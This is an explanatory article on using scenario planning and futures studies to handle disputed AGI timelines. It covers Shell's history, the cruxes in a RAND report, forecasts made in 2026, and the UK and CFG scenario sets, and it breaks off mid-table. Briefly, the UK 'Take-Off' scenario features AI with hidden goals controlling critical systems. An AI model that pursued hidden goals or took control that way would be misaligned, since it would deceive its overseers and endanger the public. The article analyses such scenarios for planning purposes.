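# Analysing disputed AI timelines with scenario planning and futures studies

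## How does exploring possible futures differ from forecasting a date?

Futures studies is research into how the future might turn out and what people can do about it now. In *Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (2013) defines the field as the study of possible, probable and preferable futures and the worldviews underlying each, and describes how it moved over about fifty years from predicting the future to mapping alternatives, and then to shaping the futures people want. In scenario planning, one of the field's methods, planners write several accounts of how the future could go and test their decisions against each. Both are now relevant to the dispute among experts over when, or whether, artificial intelligence will match people at most kinds of mental work.

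Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions vary, and a system can meet a loose one years before it meets a strict one. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on civilisation, such as doubling the rate of technological progress. AGI could exist well before AI becomes transformative, for example if firms took decades to adopt a system that could do most office work.

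Suppose a labour ministry, at the end of 2026, has to design a training programme that will run for ten years. It must choose which occupations to train for, how many teachers to hire on permanent contracts, and whether to sign long leases on college buildings the following spring. The experts it consults expect AGI anywhere from next year to after 2050, and a few doubt that it will come at all.

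A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, or the date when someone expects it. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 56% chance that AGI arrives before the programme ends. Ministry officials can weigh that number against the cost of a lease they may not need, and they can check the forecaster's record later.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to test thinking or plans. The ministry might write one in which AI progress stalls and the problem is a shortage of nurses and electricians, another in which office work changes slowly over fifteen years, and a third in which AGI arrives in the programme's second year, before the first class has graduated. Officials would learn little about how likely each scenario is, but they would learn how their options fare in each. A three-year accountancy course makes sense in the first scenario and may be worthless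 in the third, while a short course in a building whose lease has a break clause is workable in all three.

In a backcast, officials would first describe the labour market they want in 2036, perhaps one in which nobody who loses a job to AI waits more than six months for a paid retraining place. They would then work backwards to what must exist in 2033, in 2030 and next year. The arrival of AGI matters here mainly because it limits the time available.

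### How to read a timeline

In the AI debate, a timeline is a person's or a model's estimate of when a defined level of AI will arrive. The most informative kind is a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities across many years instead of naming one. Here is an invented example, as a forecaster might write it at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives, per year | Total chance by the end of the period |
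|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| 2030 | 9% | 27% |
| 2031 | 7% | 34% |
| 2032 | 6% | 40% |
| 2033 | 5% | 45% |
| 2034 | 5% | 50% |
| 2035–2040 | 3% | 68% |
| 2041–2050 | 1.5% | 83% |
| 2051–2064 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% in all | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2030. The median is the end of 2034, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The 80% interval runs from the start of 2029 to the end of 2064, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability. The distribution is right-skewed because AGI cannot arrive before the forecast is made but could arrive very late. This long tail of late dates pulls the median past the mode.

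The gap between mode and median causes much confusion. A forecaster who says "2030 is the most likely year" and one who says "even odds by the end of 2034" may hold the same belief, and the first still thinks there is a 73% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030. An average arrival date doesn't help, because there is no finite average when "never" has some probability. The useful figure for the ministry is the total probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2036, when the programme closes, rather than the mode or median. This total is the 56% given earlier.

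Forecasts of AI dates draw heavily on surveys of experts. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that a survey records what people think but not why, and that the answers could all be wrong in the same way. Avin advises reading survey results as useful evidence of what experts currently believe, not as a calibrated prediction.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer works with measurable risk. It doesn't know which house will burn next year, but it knows the rate within a narrow margin from records of many thousands of similar houses. Under deep uncertainty, by contrast, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. The European Environment Agency presents scenario planning as a method for handling this kind of uncertainty.

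AGI fits this description on every count. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that forecasters normally start with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, and that many of the largest questions about AI have no clear set of similar cases. The group also cites a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records, debated existential risks for months without reaching agreement on AI. Researchers also disagree about what would cause AGI to arrive. Two officials who agreed on all the odds could still disagree about whether a country where machines do most paid work would be a good place to live.

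People can still state a probability, and the 56% above is meaningful. But an equally well-informed expert could say 15%, and the ministry would have no record of past cases to help it choose between the two numbers.

### Possible, probable and preferable futures

The vocabulary for sorting futures owes much to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future. In 1981 he proposed a few premises for the field, which Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, adapts as follows: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and present choices can influence it. Voros argues that the future is unpredictable because no one could ever gather enough information to build a complete model of it. This does not rule out probabilistic forecasts, which do not need a complete model. The premise about influence matters more for AI, because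 the governments and companies that read AI timelines also fund, regulate and build AI systems, whereas weather forecasters cannot change the weather.

Amara divided the work of futures studies into exploring possible futures, analysing probable ones and shaping preferable ones. Later writers added plausible futures. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) defines possible futures as those that might happen given knowledge nobody has yet, such as how to build a warp drive. Plausible futures could happen based on the present understanding of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there, and preferable futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen. Calling a future plausible therefore means judging that it could happen, without claiming how likely it is.

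Voros draws these classes as a cone that widens from the present towards the future. Possible futures form a wide ring, with plausible futures inside it and probable futures inside those. A single "projected" future, the continuation of business as usual, runs along the middle. Voros adds a ring of "preposterous" futures outside the possible ones, for ideas that people refuse to entertain. Preferable futures can fall anywhere in the cone, since a person may want the projected future or a preposterous one. The drawing goes back to Charles Taylor's 1990 "cone of plausibility", by way of a 1994 diagram by Hancock and Bezold.

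The classes are judgements that people make now, and they can change. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing. When President Kennedy wanted it in 1961, the knowledge to do it did not exist. Engineers created that knowledge over the decade, and the landing went from possible to plausible to probable before it happened in 1969. People can also put the same idea in different classes at the same time. "AGI by 2029" is close to the projected future for one expert and preposterous for another. The ministry cannot use the cone to decide which expert to believe, but it can use it for a more modest purpose. Officials who think AGI by 2029 is improbable may still accept that it is plausible, and a scenario only needs to be plausible.

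*Around the future in eighty worlds* criticises the methods used with the cone for their strongly linear outlook, in which one agreed present leads to a set of rationally constructed futures. It also criticises them for trying to steer towards a destination chosen in advance. The criticism has some force here, because the parties to the AI dispute do not agree on what present systems can do.

### Three questions about the future

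In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) turned Amara's division into a guide for users by sorting scenarios by what a person wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how someone can reach a chosen target. FoAM, a European arts and research network, names two types of each kind in its guide *Scenario methods*. The examples below apply these types to the ministry.

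| Kind | Type | What the ministry would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | When will AGI arrive if research continues much as now? |
| Predictive | What-if | When will it arrive if the supply of advanced chips halves in 2028? |
| Exploratory | External | What could AI do to the labour market, whatever the ministry does? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What could follow if the ministry puts its whole budget into short courses? |
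| Normative | Preserving | How could the present colleges, with adjustments, meet the 2036 target? |
| Normative | Transforming | What would have to replace them if they cannot? |

Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as a type of scenario because many practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that early scenario writers would have objected. Most of the argument about AI timelines is easier to understand if the two terms are kept separate, with a forecast including a likelihood or an expected date and a scenario not having to. A single study can still contain both forecasts and scenarios.

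Forecasts and exploratory scenarios also need different tests. Amara and Salancik argue in *Forecasting* that futures research differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not rigour, because scientists want to test a model while futures researchers want one good enough to permit a choice. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred separate events a 56% chance, about 56 of them should occur. That test can't be applied to an exploratory scenario with no probability attached. Such a scenario can fairly be criticised if its logic is flawed or if its readers go on planning exactly as before.

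### From RAND to Shell

Scenarios entered planning through nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2009) reports in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Kahn insisted these were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later explained the method in the Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios*, writing that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". They valued the method because it forces analysts to work through details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and because it weakens "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the year 2000 will resemble 1965. They also warned against considering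 only the most plausible cases, since real events often seem implausible even in hindsight.

A separate tradition developed in France, with more focus on what ought to happen. According to the organisation Futuribles, the philosopher Gaston Berger revived the word *prospective* for this tradition in 1957, and in 1960 Bertrand de Jouvenel coined *futuribles*, meaning possible futures, and founded an international committee under that name, which the organisation still uses. Berger said in a broadcast that year that "there is a future to be made" (quoted in UP' Magazine's *Foresight*). Forecasting in the narrower sense has different origins, which Andersson (2012) traces to economic planning between the wars and the much older practice of national accounting.

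Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, drew on both the American and the French work. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that the two planners avoided the probabilities that parts of the American work had moved towards and the French statements of what should happen. They asked first of all that a scenario be plausible. They were reacting to a computer-driven planning system, introduced at Shell in 1965, that looked six years ahead and assumed a world of "more of the same". Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. Managers come to trust them, and they then fail at the large shifts, when a firm needs them most.

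In one of Shell's first attempts at scenario planning, Wack's team in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four scenarios that did not help anyone make decisions. A later set for top management was internally consistent and covered a wide range of economic growth and oil prices, but it also led to no action. Wack called such sets "first-generation" scenarios, which put numbers on uncertainties everybody already knew about. AI scenarios that consisted only of arrival dates (AGI in five years, in twenty, not at all) would have the same defect.

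The team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. It found none with both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue, and concluded that the producers would eventually hold back oil and prices would jump. In September 1972 the planners presented one family of scenarios built around that disruption and another in which it never came. They intended the second family to look implausible when examined. One of its members, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Managers were impressed, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that scenarios had to change the manager's "microcosm", the mental model of the world within which he or she makes decisions,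 or they would be "water on a stone".

Shell's 1972 scenarios got the date of the oil disruption wrong. They placed it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. By then the planners had stopped relying on a date. Their 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as predetermined, the way a flood downstream is once heavy rain has fallen in the upper Ganges. They also added two "phantom" scenarios, which they believed were illusions, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late. Five years was the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 was the time needed to pay it off, so managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early.

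This is largely Wack's account of his own work, and the later record is mixed. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell, report that top management mostly ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly ended the practice at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that the method became established only after training, coordination and a redesign of Shell's whole planning system.

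The labour ministry could use the phantom scenarios almost unchanged, with delays that match the time it takes to open a college and the length of a lease. But it could not share Wack's confidence that the event would happen. Shell's planners were convinced that the shock was coming and doubted only when, while some of the ministry's experts doubt that AGI will come at all. The ministry's set therefore needs a future without AGI that officials take as seriously as the others, and Shell's 1973 set had no equivalent.

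## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI timelines?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), shows that people who seem to disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. In an example similar to one in the report, a computer scientist tells the labour ministry to expect AGI by 2030, while an economist tells it to expect no major effect on jobs until 2045, and they could both be right. The report also examines what disagreement remains when everyone is predicting the same event. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed and checked the work.

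### Stages and definitions

The RAND report distinguishes between capability, deployment and societal transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, employment or relations between states. AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. The gaps between these stages can be long. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

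The ministry mostly needs a date for transformation, since accountants won't lose their jobs to a system that exists only in a laboratory. An agency that worries about cyberattacks needs a date for capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it.

Even people who agree to discuss capability use different thresholds for it. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". Other definitions require a machine to match a typical worker in most professions, or the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Some include physical work, and some set a maximum price. Hendrycks and colleagues instead score AI on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, and by their measure GPT-4 reached 27% of AGI and GPT-5 57%. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations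 varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected to have.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues shows how much forecasts can depend on the definition used. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. Rewording a question about the same milestone also moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

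Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap partly by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful because the survey asked when each milestone would become feasible. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. So much of the gap probably reflects how people respond to the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range that draws on answers to both questions, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

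Better definitions would not end the dispute. The RAND report observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. It traces their differences to three cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's timeline.

### Is scaling enough?

Developers have improved language models largely by training them with more computing power and more data. The models' error rate has fallen along a predictable curve, known as a scaling law, as these inputs have grown by several orders of magnitude. Some researchers see no reason for the curve to break at any particular size. They expect larger models, with better training methods and access to software tools, to reach AGI without a fundamentally new design.

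Their opponents range from people who think a few targeted inventions are missing to people who think the whole approach lacks something basic. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that models trained to predict the next word have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. Another worry is that developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. More pessimistic critics argue that current systems cannot even invent their own successors, because that would take creative leaps they cannot reliably make.

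When the RAND report appeared in early 2026, models were competent in coding, medicine and mathematics but struggled with long chains of reasoning and problems unlike their training data. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research that bear on the doubts about creativity. In these results, the model Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers.

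If the result holds up, it weakens the claim that current systems lack the judgement for original research. It would provide less evidence about the rest of the economy, because a hospital's staffing plan is harder to check than a task with a known answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, replies to the sceptics more generally in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He argues that claims of an approaching "wall" have a terrible record, since AI has overcome every named barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but that this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate data in huge quantities. The record is evidence for his view, but it doesn't prove that AI will overcome the next barrier.

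To settle this crux, the RAND paper proposes watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to unfamiliar tasks, questions of cause and effect, and problems with many steps. Researchers do not yet have tests that reliably distinguish this kind of generalisation from clever reuse of the training data.

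### How fast would AI spread?

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through firms, institutions and daily life. People who expect it to be slow point to regulation, liability, the reorganisation of firms, and the factories and robots that physical work would need. Workers and voters may also resist. On this view, ChatGPT's early growth is a misleading guide to the speed of diffusion, because signing up is much quicker than rebuilding a company around a new technology, which takes years.

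The opposing argument is that AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that a company adopting computers had to hire an IT department, security experts and trainers, whereas an AGI could fill all those roles from the day the contract was signed. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt.

Two findings supported the slow side in the RAND report. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish labour-market data showed minimal effects from AI through early 2024. The METR result is now out of date. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, cites a later METR study in which AI made programmers between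 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought even this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Sales have also grown faster than enthusiasts expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had short timelines. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but they may not have reorganised their work around it.

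Sarma and colleagues suspect that this crux will be the hardest to settle step by step. Slow diffusion would produce weak productivity figures, but so would the early stage of a fast transformation, while firms were still investing in reorganisation. Optimists add that today's figures provide little evidence about machines able to remove their own obstacles.

Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He estimates a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He reasons that personal computers took about twenty years to spread and that AI has so far spread faster. By his estimate, if AGI arrived in 2030, there would be a 50% chance that people still did more than half of knowledge work in 2040, four years after the ministry's programme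 closes.

### How fast would AI pass human level?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People also define its speed differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output would grow far faster than it ever has.

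Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and that each advance will affect the world before the next arrives. Those who expect a rapid takeoff describe a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and the improved version does the same work faster. Years of progress could then take months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and out of public view. Other researchers expect bottlenecks. If ideas become harder to find, or research has to wait for chips and data, it could take a decade or more to get from AI that fully automates research to AI that far exceeds people at everything.

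In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, the best-known formal treatment, even modest early automation produces substantial acceleration, which supports the feedback argument. But the results depend heavily on guesses about how far AI can replace researchers, and no independent team has systematically tested the model.

Direct evidence has grown since the RAND report was published. That report cites a 2024 study, RE-Bench, in which AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but people made better use of longer periods. According to Epoch AI, the best AI score on RE-Bench rose from about 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, where 1 is a human expert baseline. Epoch AI cautions that the tasks are much tidier than real research. The AI Futures Project also cites surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times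 to 4 times in seven months. The group thinks the staff probably overestimate the speedup, but it argues that a constant bias would not explain the rise. The group's own model has moved a little towards the bottleneck view, because it now includes the time it takes to train a new model with improved methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The most useful measure would be the share of AI research that AI does. Even that could mislead because, as the RAND paper points out, more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. AI companies hold the best data, such as internal productivity records, and they have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

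### From cruxes to camps

RAND describes three archetypes, each with its own combination of answers, and splits one of them in two.

| Position | Is scaling enough? | Diffusion | Takeoff | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | Shortened by AI-driven research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | No, targeted inventions needed | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
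| Paradigm-shift advocate, skeptical end | No, new paradigm needed | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptic | Possibly | Slow | Possibly fast inside laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a scaling maximalist. LeCun is a paradigm-shift advocate, as is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is among the more skeptical of that group. Economic skeptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, may accept an early date for AGI and still expect the economy to change slowly. A maximalist who cites a new benchmark record therefore does not address their main argument.

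In practice, people mix these answers. Alexander's median estimate is four years for the step from AGI to AI that clearly surpasses top human geniuses, and ten years for the diffusion gap. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. This combines a maximalist's view of how fast AI will improve with something close to a skeptic's view of how fast workplaces will adopt it.

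### Estimates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project published its newest timelines update in August 2026. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest model in the update uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

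The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives May 2029. With the original uplift and a doubling time of ten months, it gives early 2030.

Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves limited weight, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods and concede that they may have favoured their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the full model overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so the ministry should not read them as plain predictions.

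Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario appeared, and as December 2030 the following January. By April 2026, his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters who share a model can still disagree. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader remarked that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were no closer together than before, although Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

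The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date, based on a survey of the institute's expert panel in April and May. Under its demanding definition, a commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

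The panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by the headline year of 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the later 2050s.

The panel also forecasts its own future opinion, which has caused confusion before. An earlier survey asked members what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that a forecaster who is certain that 23% of colleagues will call progress "rapid" has not put a 23% chance on rapid progress. The institute then changed its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

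Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, falls between these groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the site's estimate as of February 2026, based on nearly 2,000 responses and a four-part definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think such sites lean towards earlier dates because their questions need criteria narrow enough to be judged, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. The philosopher Toby Ord collects further estimates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, including a comparatively long one from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

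| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | Nobel-laureate level in multiple fields | Within one to two years |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026, in Rodriguez and Cox | Full automation of AI research and development | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, if nothing slows progress | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
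| Metaculus, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | AGI by a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Alexander, 2026, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord, 2026, Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, 2025, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
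| Expert panel, April–May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

LeCun's estimate is looser. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

Some of these forecasters agree more than their medians suggest. Ord points out that earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. People who fear an early arrival stress that it could come within a few years, while more conservative people stress that it will probably take longer, and Ord's own distribution supports both claims.

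### Why track records cannot decide

The ministry cannot choose an adviser by their record on AGI, because nobody has one. AGI is a single event, and the advisers' forecasts of it have not yet come due. The RAND report cites Armstrong and Sotala, who analysed 95 older predictions and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, though the dataset is small.

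Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner, and cautious ones have done badly. The expert panel's spring survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. This is a reason to expect faster progress in software than the panel did, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will meet a definition of AGI that covers every non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost.

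People with short AI timelines may be no better or worse at short-range forecasting than people with long ones. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. Overall, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards AGI, so they could predict identical scores and still have timelines more than a decade apart.

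It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, whose participants never agreed about AI, 169 experts and superforecasters also answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of these that had come due by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is still an open question whether people who do well over three years also do well over five to eight. The institute expects to learn more from questions that come due by 2030, about three years after the ministry must decide on its leases.

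## How are sets of AI scenarios built, and where do they put imminent arrival?

The labour ministry cannot tell from track records which adviser to believe, so it has to plan for several futures. People who write scenarios from imagination tend to pick futures that are already under discussion. The ministry's three scenarios (a stall in AI progress, slow change in office work, and early AGI) differ mainly in how soon AI affects jobs. None covers an early AGI that one foreign company controls, or one that firms refuse to trust.

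Planners use morphological analysis to find such gaps. They list the factors that matter, give each a few possible values, write out every combination, and remove those whose values are inconsistent with each other. They then develop a few of the remaining combinations into scenarios. For example, ministry officials might choose three factors: whether AGI exists by 2030, whether firms take three years or fifteen to adopt new AI, and whether AI suppliers are many or few. With two values each, these factors give eight combinations, probably including some that nobody at the ministry had considered.

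The number of combinations doubles with every extra yes/no factor, so analysts usually test pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Nine yes/no factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values (36 pairs of factors, with four pairs of values each). Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations, which makes the method practical but also gives a single debatable judgement a large effect on which scenarios remain.

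### The UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is a compact example. The office built the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are highly uncertain and highly important to the outcome. These were the capability of AI, who owns and can access it, its safety, how much people use it, and geopolitics.

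The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, explains the later steps. The team described two plausible extremes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested each extreme against every other and eliminated the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

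The 2026 update has six uncertainties. Reviewers' comments led the office to separate job losses from adoption, because AI could be used everywhere and still mostly help workers rather than replace them. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5. Combining only the extremes of each scale would give 64 combinations, and using every point would give 15,625. The team used the scales as a framework for rewriting the earlier scenarios. It also added a scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities better.

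| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 | Losses mostly confined to junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn, but freely available models nearly match the best | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks that a remote worker could do, by 2030 | Some losses, many new jobs, people still supervise most tasks |
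| Transformation Economy | Most tasks that a remote worker could do, from 2029 | A large share of cognitive workers displaced by 2030 |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Widespread losses, and AI with hidden goals controls critical systems |

The last column shows the benefit of using several factors. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have almost the same AI at almost the same time but would require very different training programmes. A ministry that planned only around an arrival date would miss this difference.

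The number of these scenarios that include AGI by 2030 depends on the definition. Only Take-Off meets a strict one. Three of the five meet a looser one, because AI that can do most of a remote worker's tasks comes close to doing most economically valuable cognitive work. AI improves even in Slow Burn, since the office sets the ends of its scales relative to the present and the lowest capability score still means AI substantially better than today's.

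### What the Centre for Future Generations ruled out

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a more complicated analysis in 2025. CFG started with 25 parameters, which would have given more than 33 million combinations if each were a yes/no question. It cut them to nine, looking for parameters that mattered to decisions and were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped some as "upstream" because they act mainly through other parameters. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, matters largely through its effect on chip supplies and the US-China rivalry. It dropped others as "downstream" because they mainly follow from the rest, including job losses, which CFG judged to depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

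The nine remaining questions, in simplified form, were whether by the end of the scenario:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can make AI research at least three times as fast;
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse of AI;
- developers have a method of "scalable alignment", which keeps AI committed to their goals even when people can no longer judge its work;
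- the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors;
- anyone can download a very powerful "open-weight" model;
- the US and Chinese governments are in an all-out AI race;
- at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI.

Nine yes/no answers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG describes four exclusions but doesn't report how many combinations remain after each one, so the counts below are an illustration based on its definitions.

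| Excluded combination | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 512 |
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | 128 | 384 |
| A US-China race without automated AI research | 64 | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no treaty | 40 | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models with one of the two answers on safeguards | 70 | 210 |

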